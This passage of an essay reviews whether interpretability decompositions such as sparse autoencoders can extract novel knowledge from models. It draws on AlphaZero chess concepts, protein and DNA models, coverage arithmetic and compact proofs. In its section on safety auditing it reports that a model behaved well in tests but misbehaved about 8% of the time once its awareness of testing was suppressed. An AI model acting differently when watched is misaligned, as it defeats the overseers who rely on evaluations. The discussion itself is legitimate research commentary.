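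Even so, inputs that are unfamiliar to a model are very different from knowledge that is unfamiliar to people. The typos made the models perform worse. With typos in only 5% of the words, Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. Someone hoping to learn from a model is interested in the opposite case, where the model does well on something people do not understand. Both the model and the SAE may have seen millions of examples of that pattern. The study therefore supports the argument about training text but provides little evidence about knowledge that is new to people.

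### What could make coverage as high, or higher

Knowledge that improves many of a model's predictions is probably present on many tokens, so it is worth a dictionary slot even if no one has named it.

People may also miss a pattern that isn't rare, because it involves too many variables at once or occurs in data that nobody can read by eye, such as protein sequences. A motif could appear in thousands of proteins and have no name because nobody has looked for it. It would be common in the data of a model trained only on proteins, and all the slots in that model's dictionary would go to protein features. A language model might represent the same motif on one token in a billion, if at all.

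A new idea may also combine familiar ones. The dictionary could then have a feature for each part of the idea, as in the New York City example, and a larger dictionary would not make the combination easier to notice.

If much of the error is noise or distortion, searching it is less worthwhile, but this does not change how well the decomposition covers novel concepts.

### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

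The chess work on AlphaZero is the best-documented case of people learning from a network's activations, and it offers some support to both sides. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that many of AlphaZero's representations corresponded closely to human chess concepts, although it had trained without human games. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) then looked for concepts that people lack.

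They did not use a dictionary. AlphaZero chooses its moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. For each position, the researchers took the line of play that AlphaZero preferred and some worse lines from the same search, and looked for a direction v in activation space that separated them:

make ‖v‖₁ as small as possible, such that v · z_t⁺ ≥ v · z_t⁻ at every step t

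Here z_t⁺ is the activation after t moves of the preferred line, and z_t⁻ is the activation at the same point in a worse line. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, sets most of those entries to zero. If a plan works by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed. To find concepts AlphaZero had learned late in training, the researchers used only positions where two versions of it, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move.

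Two filters followed. The first tested whether another network could learn the concept. The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final one in fewer than 20% of a concept's positions, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter compared AlphaZero's own games with those of grandmasters. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from each set through the network. In the layer they concentrated on, the activations from AlphaZero's games filled 8,269 of 16,384 dimensions, and those from human games filled 7,857. For each candidate, they then calculated

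novelty = error in rebuilding v from k directions of the human games − error in rebuilding v from k directions of AlphaZero's games

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every k they tried, which removed another 27.1% of the candidates that were left.

The novelty score measures whether a direction is more typical of positions in AlphaZero's games than of positions in human games. A concept could pass because grandmasters tend to avoid such positions, even if they understand them well. The real test of novelty was therefore whether strong players already knew the ideas.

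Four grandmasters, including current and former world champions, each tried puzzles for three or four of the concepts, studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
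| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the players went from 25% to 47%. Results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept. The study had no comparison group of players who studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions, so some of the gain could come from the players learning to look for strange moves in general. The researchers acknowledge this, though they think players of this strength are less susceptible to it.

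One concept shows how a new idea can consist of familiar parts. In one of its puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first played it to g5, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and only then retreated to e3. With the pawn on h6, White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and stand better, but without it the same sacrifice loses. Players have long known about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but the grandmaster missed this use of them. When the researchers linked the concept to others that people had labelled, the strongest links were to gaining space and recapturing pieces, and a dictionary might well have features for both.

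The same example supports the argument about chains, because the idea is a plan that unfolds over many moves, and the researchers needed AlphaZero's search as well as its network to find it. Someone reading the active features for a single position might see "space" and "recapture" and have no reason to connect them.

The concepts were also hard to put into words. Schut and colleagues did not try to teach them to the grandmasters by description, and they warn that their written summaries may not capture the concepts fully. They point out that any description in ordinary language will resemble existing concepts, because words are tied to ideas people already have, and that a new concept may need a new word. An automated pipeline that scores features by their written explanations could easily have discarded these concepts.

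Some ideas may be hard to learn even from examples. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, describes a concept in which AlphaZero prioritizes space and active pieces over regaining a lost pawn or protecting its king. One grandmaster found the right move in a puzzle before the training, but afterwards rejected the right move in a new puzzle because the opponent seemed able to keep the extra pawn.

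The researchers did not train an SAE on AlphaZero, so none of this shows whether one would have had features for the 13 concepts. Their method also finds only single directions with few non-zero entries, so it would have missed concepts represented in other ways. They say they found only a subset of all possible concepts.

### Protein, DNA and medical models

In models of a single scientific domain, unfamiliar concepts may be common in the training data, so decompositions should cover them comparatively well. In July 2025, Anthropic reviewed five studies that applied SAEs to models of proteins, DNA and gene activity, using the versions available in December 2024.

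InterPLM, a study by Simon and Zou, trained SAEs on a small protein model and found several cases in which a feature revealed a gap in a database. In one, a feature for the Nudix box, a sequence pattern in certain enzymes, was strongly active on a protein that the Swiss-Prot database did not list as having the pattern. Another database, InterPro, confirmed that the protein has it.

A feature in Evo 2, a large DNA model, was active on prophages, which are stretches of viral DNA inside bacterial genomes. It was also active on unannotated regions that turned out to contain genes typical of prophages. The same feature responded to the fragments of viral DNA that bacteria store in their CRISPR immune system. It stayed active when the researchers scrambled these fragments, but not when they scrambled the repeated sequences between them. The feature may therefore respond to where viral DNA normally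 sits in a CRISPR region, rather than to the viral sequence itself.

In both cases the concept was already known, and the discovery was a new place where it applied. A dictionary can produce this kind of discovery if it covers known concepts well, even if it covers no unknown ones. The confirmation came from other databases or from the genes in the region. Anthropic notes that validating biological findings requires laboratory experiments, but describes none for these.

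The closest thing to an unknown concept comes from InterProt, a study of a larger protein model. Some of the model's features helped predict how well a protein can be produced in hamster cells, which drug makers use to manufacture proteins, but had no clear biological meaning. They might correspond to mechanisms that nobody has described, or they might be mixtures of known properties, such as length and charge, or quirks of the dataset. The researchers had a reason to keep these features because they predicted something useful, but equally obscure features with no measured outcome to predict would probably have gone unnoticed.

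These studies also show that coverage is incomplete even for known concepts. In a study of the three-billion-weight model behind ESMFold, which predicts protein structures, an SAE with 10,240 features covered 49% of the Swiss-Prot concepts tested. This figure does not measure coverage of unknown concepts, but it gives a baseline for comparison.

The review does not include a count of the features that matched no annotation. Such a count would be hard to interpret because, besides features for unknown biology, it would include features that split or merge known concepts and features for known concepts missing from the database.

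The medical image network that revealed unknown cell shapes seems to have yielded more new knowledge than the medical language SAEs. The features researchers reported from those SAEs were for things doctors already know.

Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, argues in *On Optimism for Interpretability* that scientific models may contain conceptual frameworks beyond current human understanding, and that extracting them will become one of the main ways of doing science. The essay's best example so far is that a species' place on the tree of life can be recovered from Evo 2's activations. Biologists already knew that tree, which is how the researchers could tell they had found it. The essay also concedes that nobody knows exactly how much of a model's behaviour interpretability can eventually explain.

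### What a model can put into words

People can learn some of what a model knows by asking it, so reading its internals is more valuable for knowledge that the model uses but cannot report. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* offers a way to separate these two kinds of knowledge. Its title refers to a neuroscience theory that only a small part of the brain's activity is available for speech and deliberate thought. Anthropic's plain-language companion, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), gives adjusting posture and controlling breathing as examples of activity outside that part.

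The method, called the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change to the activation x changes the final layer's activations at the same token and every later one. They averaged these effects over a thousand passages of text to get a single matrix J, and then calculated

readout = softmax(W × norm(J × x))

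The matrix W turns a final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary, norm is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Averaging picks out what an activation tends to make the model say across contexts, rather than in one particular context. The result is a list of words. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the raw sequence of a protein, for example, the list for its middle layers included the protein's biological function.

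Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction, and the paper uses "J-space" to mean the set of activations that can be built from a few of these directions. Most of the model's features lie outside the J-space. When the J-space was suppressed, the model could still write fluently, parse its input and make many automatic inferences, but it did poorly at more complex reasoning.

If most features lie outside the J-space, a model probably uses a lot of information that it could not report. This is a reason to examine its internals, but it does not show that dictionaries cover what lies outside the J-space less well. An SAE is trained to reconstruct the whole activation, so it has features both inside and outside the J-space.

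In its basic form, the lens has one direction for each token, so it cannot represent a concept whose name takes several tokens, although the paper describes extensions that can. A concept with no name is even harder to represent, because it could only show up as a combination of existing words, much as the protein's function appeared under a name that biologists had already given it. A reader might recognise an unfamiliar combination as a clue to a new concept, but could also mistake it for noise.

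### Why successes do not show what was missed

All the successes described here come from something researchers managed to read, either a feature in a dictionary or a direction that a search found. They prove that some novel knowledge is readable, but they cannot show what share of it is.

Published discoveries give only a minimum for how much of a model's novel knowledge its dictionary captures. Suppose a model holds a thousand things that nobody knows. Its dictionary might have features for 500 of them or for only 20. Five published discoveries would fit either case, and more than 20 would rule out only the second. A lack of discoveries would be no more informative, because researchers may not have looked, or may have discarded the relevant features as meaningless.

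Comparing two independent searches would help. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in a second. In the same way, if one method finds 40 novel concepts, another finds 30, and 10 appear in both lists, the total is about

40 × 30 ÷ 10 = 120

The estimate assumes that the two methods find concepts independently. SAEs and the AlphaZero search both look for single directions, so they probably find many of the same easy concepts and miss many of the same hard ones. That would make the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The estimate would still be a rough minimum, and if it were far above the number of concepts already found, that would suggest many remain undiscovered.

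### An experiment that would test the claim

A direct test needs concepts that were once unknown but that researchers can now check. Protein models suit this test because many of them learn only from sequences, without the names or descriptions that biologists attach to proteins, so they cannot have learned a concept by reading about it. Biologists have added concepts to their databases over several decades, and a recently described one can stand in for an unknown one.

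The experiment could work as follows:

1. Divide the concepts in a database such as Swiss-Prot into those that biologists described long ago and those that they described recently.
2. For each concept, train a linear probe on the raw activations, and drop the concept if the probe fails, since the model may not represent it. Changing the activation along the probe's direction would show whether the model also uses it.
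3. Find the SAE feature that best matches each remaining concept, and count the concept as covered if the match passes a fixed threshold on proteins not used to choose the feature.
4. Compare the coverage of old and recent concepts, first overall and then between concepts that are equally common in the SAE's training data.
5. Repeat the comparison with larger dictionaries.

Suppose coverage were 50% for old concepts and 30% for recent ones. If the gap disappeared when equally common concepts were compared, rarity would explain it, and researchers could expect larger dictionaries or more specialised data to close it. If the gap remained, recent concepts would be harder to represent for some other reason, such as involving more steps. If coverage were instead the same for both, the claim that novel knowledge is likely to sit in the remainder would have little support, at least for proteins.

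By the usual statistical standards, detecting a difference between rates of 50% and 30% would take about 93 concepts in each group, and detecting one between 50% and 40% would take about 390. InterPLM checked its features against 433 concepts in total, so a study of that size could detect the larger difference but probably not the smaller one.

Researchers could also test whether the interpretation step discards novel features. They would take the features that matched recent concepts and ask a language model to explain them, using a model whose training ended before biologists described those concepts. If its explanations were clearly worse than those it gave for features matching older concepts, an automated pipeline would probably discard features for things nobody has named yet.

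The same comparison is possible in chess. AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary, but Leela Chess Zero is open source and built on the same design. Researchers could apply the method of Schut and colleagues to it, use novelty scores to divide the resulting concepts into more and less novel groups, and check how many in each group have a feature in an SAE trained on the same layer. Because both methods look for single directions, this would probably overstate coverage in both groups, perhaps more in the novel one.

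Neither version would settle the matter for concepts that are still unknown. Biologists were able to find and put into words the concepts they described last year. Those they have not found may be stranger, and an SAE might miss more of them. The protein result also might not apply to language models, where novel knowledge may be far rarer in the data.

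## How complete a decomposition must be to be useful

Nobody has run such an experiment, so nobody knows what share of a model's novel concepts any dictionary covers. How much that matters depends on whether the reader wants one true finding, a full list of what the model knows in some field, a whole chain of reasoning, or evidence that the model knows nothing more.

### What each goal needs

Suppose that every item of knowledge in a model has the same chance c of having a feature, that these chances are independent, and that a reader looks at every feature and recognises what it stands for. If the model holds n items, then

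average number found = c × n

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − c)^n

chance of finding all of them = c^n

The last line also gives the chance that a reader can follow every step in a chain of n steps.

Claiming that something is absent takes one more assumption. Suppose the reader begins by thinking it equally likely that the model holds one unknown fact about a disease and that it holds none. If they read the whole dictionary and find nothing, the chance that the fact is there without a feature is

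(1 − c) ÷ (2 − c)

| Goal | c = 1% | c = 50% | c = 80% | c = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find at least one of five items | 5% | 97% | 99.97% | Almost certain |
| Find all five | Almost 0 | 3% | 33% | 95% |
| Read a whole ten-step chain | Almost 0 | 0.1% | 11% | 90% |
| Chance of a missed fact after finding none | 49.7% | 33% | 17% | 1% |

At 80% coverage, a reader finds four of five items on average, which would be enough for most people looking for ideas. Someone who needs all five gets them only about a third of the time. The difference between the coverage needed to find one item and to find all of them grows with the number of items. If a model holds a hundred, 2.3% coverage gives a reader a 90% chance of finding at least one, but the same chance of finding them all requires 99.9% coverage.

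Independence is probably the weakest of these assumptions, because a dictionary trained on web pages might cover cooking thoroughly and metallurgy hardly at all. In the extreme case, it has features for everything in 80% of fields and for nothing in the rest. The chance of reading a whole ten-step chain within one field rises from 11% to 80%, while the chance of finding at least one of five facts in that field falls from 99.97% to 80%. Uneven coverage therefore makes complete lists and chains easier to read but a single finding harder to reach, although a reader can compensate by searching several fields.

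A chain with a gap in it can still be useful. For example, researchers described how a network does modular addition before anyone could explain every step. At 80% coverage, a ten-step chain has at most one missing step 38% of the time and at most two 68% of the time. In the grammar experiments on Gemma 2 2B, the answer appeared as a readable feature even though the model had used the error to reach it. That answer may be enough for a scientist who has another way to check it.

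### A remainder biased against novelty

The table treats known and novel items alike. Suppose instead that a dictionary covers 80% of the items people already know and 1% of the novel ones. If a model holds a hundred novel items, the dictionary yields one of them on average, with a 37% chance of yielding none. A dictionary that covered novel items as well as familiar ones would yield eighty on average. Tests on familiar concepts would give the same result for both dictionaries, so a reader could not use them to determine which kind they had.

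Knowledge extraction can still work when a decomposition leaves much of the network unexplained, if the unexplained part is a random sample of what the model knows, but it fails if that part contains nearly all the novel knowledge.

Coverage is also only one of the factors that limit the yield, because nobody can read ten million features closely. If a reader picks features at random,

findings = novel items × coverage × share of features read × chance of recognising a novel one

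If there are 100 novel items, the decomposition covers 80% of them, and a person reads 1% of the features with an even chance of recognising a novel one, the expected yield is 0.4 findings. Raising coverage to 99% increases the yield to about 0.5, while reading twice as many features increases it to 0.8. In the earlier example, where one feature in 100,000 was novel, a person who spent a minute on each feature would need about 1,700 hours to reach a novel one. A good way of choosing which features to read, such as InterProt's data on protein production, could therefore help more than a decomposition that leaves less unexplained.

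### Checking a finding outside the model

A partial decomposition can be useful in science because people can often test a finding without the network. A biologist can look for a predicted mechanism in the laboratory, a mathematician can try to prove a conjecture, and a chess player can try a plan in a game. If the finding holds up, it does not matter how much of the network is still unexplained or whether the feature that led to the finding was labelled correctly.

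Checks like these can also make a method useful when most of its findings are false. Suppose that 5 of 50 candidate findings are true, and that an experiment confirms 90% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. On average, it will confirm 4.5 true findings and 2.25 false ones, so two thirds of the confirmed findings are true, compared with a tenth of the candidates. Testing the confirmed findings with a second, independent experiment that has the same error rates raises the share to 97%.

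Outside checks are less likely to expose errors in an extracted rule when its exceptions are in the remainder. Suppose a reader extracts the rule that a certain drug is safe. The model also represents an exception for people with a gene variant carried by one person in 10,000, but no feature captures it. A trial of 1,000 people would have about a 90% chance of including nobody with the variant, so it would probably confirm the rule. The reader would then wrongly conclude that the drug is safe for people with the variant, though the model would have answered correctly.

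*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a written dialogue between AI safety researchers, discusses a neuron in a language model that researchers had labelled as detecting French. A sceptical participant pointed out that several neurons probably fit that label, and they can't all be doing the same thing. Each is likely to do something more specific, in which case much of its usefulness to the model would lie in the difference between its actual value and the value the label predicts. More tests on French text would still confirm the label.

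The participants also estimated that replacing an induction head with code that strictly copies whatever followed the current word the last time that word appeared would recover only 10% to 20% of what the head contributes to the model's predictions. The rest would come from looser variants of this rule or from something else.

The unexplained remainder was less surprising in a third case, an attention head in GPT-2 small that lowers the probability of words that have already appeared in the text. Restricting the head to this behaviour kept 77% of its contribution, and restricting it to a more specific account of how it works kept 30% to 40%. One participant recalled that the researchers then looked at cases where the head helped but their definition did not apply, and mostly found variants of the same behaviour.

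Without improving the decomposition, a reader can look for exceptions to the extracted rule by comparing it with the model's answers on many inputs. Where they disagree, either the rule is incomplete or the model is wrong, and an experiment on that kind of case can show which. In the drug example, the reader could run the model on a million invented patients, about a hundred of them with the variant, at far less cost than a trial. This works only if the inputs include the relevant detail, and someone who had never thought of the gene might leave it out.

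### The cost of accounting for everything

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to explain a very small network completely. They trained 151 transformers, each with one layer, one attention head and no MLP, to name the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the transformers were right on 99.92% of possible inputs.

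The researchers found that the head attends about 3.4 times as much to each number as to the next smaller one, whatever their order, and copies the number it attends to. For example, if the input is 40, 41, 40, 40, the 41 gets about 53% of the attention, so the network answers 41.

Gross and colleagues then used this explanation to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy. The proof has to assume that the parts of the network the explanation leaves out behave in whatever way would reduce accuracy the most, an assumption they call pessimal ablation. This is much stricter than the substitution experiments on SAEs.

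The table compares several proofs. The last column counts the values that the explanation does not specify, which the proof must get from the network itself.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% | 1.1 billion |
| Treat the network's three pathways separately | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Also use the explanation of attention | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
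| Also approximate two of the pathways | 2 million | 28.3% | 8,000 |

Running the network on every input requires no understanding of it, but this is possible only because there are just 16.8 million inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible passages of 100 tokens. The other proofs need millions of times less computation but guarantee less. The last one guarantees only 28% accuracy for networks that are almost always right, and some cruder versions guarantee practically nothing. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee was stronger for networks that fitted the explanation more closely.

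The worst problem was that small errors compound. The network's attention scores come from multiplying several matrices together, and approximating the final product by its main pattern leaves only a small error. When Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combine, the limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. If each of 50 steps could be off by 10% in either direction, the result could be off by a factor of 117 in the worst case, whereas independent errors would mostly cancel and leave it off by a factor of about 2. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors in a network do not build up, and they suggest that future work could settle for estimates of the typical case.

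The explanation also has exceptions, because the copying step does not reliably favour the number itself when that number is below about 7. Only about one input in 7,000 has all four numbers that small, so a thousand random tests would have an 87% chance of including no such input.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation for accuracy and simplicity, however it was found. But compact proofs have so far taught researchers little about the networks themselves. Gross and colleagues report that their proofs led to no fundamentally new insights, and Sharkey and colleagues consider proofs of important properties of large, general models well beyond what interpretability can support.

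Assuming the worst about the remainder makes more sense for safety auditing than for science. An auditor wants to claim that a model has no mechanism that would make it deliberately misbehave, and one missed mechanism makes that claim false, whereas a scientist who misses a discovery still has the others. Behavioural tests are also a less reliable check for the auditor, because a model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, but misbehaved about 8% of the time after researchers suppressed its awareness of the testing. The researchers needed to understand only one direction in the model's activations to show that the clean result was misleading, but this could not show that nothing else was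 wrong.

### Whether to aim for complete understanding

The case for reverse engineering a whole network, as Olah imagined when he compared it to decompiling code, starts from the observation that networks and people can solve the same problem differently. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that recognise fish by the fingers of the people holding them. No person can predict a protein's structure from its sequence, so we can't look for a human method in a network that does. This is a good reason to start from the network's own parts instead of a list of human concepts, but a weaker reason to insist on interpreting every part.

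*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal statement by a researcher at OpenAI, defends full understanding. It compares partial methods to finding a bug by printing out a few values at a time, instead of using a proper debugger that would show at once how many assumptions were wrong. It also points to progress since 2022, when researchers' explanation of how a language model chooses between two names at the end of a sentence involved more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. OpenAI's later work explains behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but it does so by training new, sparser models designed to be readable, and the method cannot itself scale to frontier models. The post also acknowledges that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests the author can think of.

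DeepMind's team had already concluded that near-complete reverse engineering was far out of reach, and attributed the field's successes to "highly-incomplete but useful understanding of models". The team spent much of 2024 lowering the reconstruction error of SAEs at a given sparsity, but learned little from this because nobody knew what error was low enough or what a given error allowed someone to do. They learned more from concrete tasks, such as the detection of harmful requests described earlier, and concluded that SAEs are most useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for. This use needs the least coverage, because a single true finding is enough.

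Neel Nanda, who leads the team and was first author of the modular addition study, had already lowered his expectations. According to the summary of his July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help, provided that other techniques fill the gaps. If the two figures are independent, a reader would pick up any given concept 81% of the time and all ten steps of a ten-step chain 12% of the time.

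Critics reply that concrete tasks can crowd out discovery. One commenter on DeepMind's post asked how Newton or Darwin could have predicted what their theories would be good for. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* similarly objects to judging interpretability by whether some downstream measure improves. DeepMind's team accepts that undirected research may produce more of the biggest breakthroughs and wants part of the field to pursue it, but thinks too many researchers already do. The disagreement matters less for extracting knowledge, because outside checks can test a discovery concretely even if nobody predicted it.

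Participants in the dialogue on mechanistic interpretability disagreed about how much of a model's performance an explanation has to recover. The sceptics estimated that a model recovering less than 98% of GPT-4's performance, measured from a baseline that uses only the frequencies of words or word pairs, would perform no better than GPT-3.5. The missing 2% could then contain everything that makes GPT-4 special. The other side replied that GPT-4 gets a few crucial things right that GPT-3.5 gets wrong, rather than being slightly better everywhere. If so, researchers could concentrate on those cases.

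One of the participants proposed extracting an explanation from a large model, adding it to a small one, and testing whether the small model gets 80% of the way to the large one's performance on a task where they differ greatly. Success would show that the explanation contained the important part of what the large model knows about that task, however much of the network remained unexplained.

#### A network larger than anyone's understanding of it

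Another objection is that a useful network will always contain more than a person can understand. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argued that this is because reality is very detailed and AI systems inherit much of that detail. Studying only the relevant part of the network for each question does not fully solve the problem, because a perfect answer must also rule out hidden structure elsewhere that would change it. Imperfect answers are also hard to trust. For example, when researchers remove one component, others may compensate for it, which hides what it was doing.

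This is a strong objection to claims of completeness but a weaker one to extraction, because a scientist can keep the part of a model's knowledge that people can understand and discard the rest, as scientists do with any detailed record of the world. How much of the model's advantage this loses depends on how that advantage is distributed. Suppose a model predicts a disease better than doctors do because of 1,000 separate patterns, and a person can learn 50 of them. If all the patterns matter equally, the 50 provide 5% of the advantage. If the r-th most important pattern contributes in proportion to 1/r, the top 50 provide about 60%. In the first case, doctors who learned the 50 patterns would be hardly any better at predicting the disease, even if every pattern were true.

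#### Running the system instead of reading it

*The limited upside of interpretability* argues that reading a network's internals cannot replace running it. The post borrows the idea of computational irreducibility from ecology. An astronomer can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without simulating every step, but some systems, possibly including many ecosystems, allow no such shortcut. If advanced AI systems are like that, the most efficient way to predict what one will do in some environment is to run it there. The post cites as a warning the Human Brain Project, which spent years and $1.6 billion trying to build a detailed simulation of the brain and made little progress.

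A commenter replied that coarse predictions can be easy even when exact ones are impossible. Nobody can predict AlphaZero's moves without running it, but someone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. The author agreed that only exact prediction was hopeless, but remained somewhat pessimistic about coarse prediction. The post allows for simple higher-level laws, such as the law relating the pressure and temperature of a gas, which can be stated without describing individual molecules.

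People who want to learn from a model can also run it as often as they like, since microscope AI only rules out letting it act in the world. They want to learn about a subject such as proteins or chess, and predicting the model is at most a means to that. The objection still applies if no short rule predicts the subject itself. A model might predict an ecosystem well by imitating all its interactions, and then it would contain no short rule to extract.

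#### Learning from behaviour

*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) doubts that people will learn much from models' internals. Like Filan's review of the microscope proposal, it points out that go players have learned from programs' games. It also argues that microscope AI isn't needed for facts that are already written down, because a search engine can find them. If discovering a fact takes experiments, the system has to act in the world and is no longer a microscope. The essay allows that a model might find a deep pattern in its training data without experimenting, but suspects that a model able to do this would be too capable to be safe.

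However, a person can do the experiments if the model supplies something worth testing. Small protein models trained only on sequences have also learned patterns that exposed gaps in databases, and these models are not generally considered dangerously capable. The chess study by Schut and colleagues combined reading internals with learning from behaviour. The researchers chose positions by reading AlphaZero's activations, but taught through its moves.
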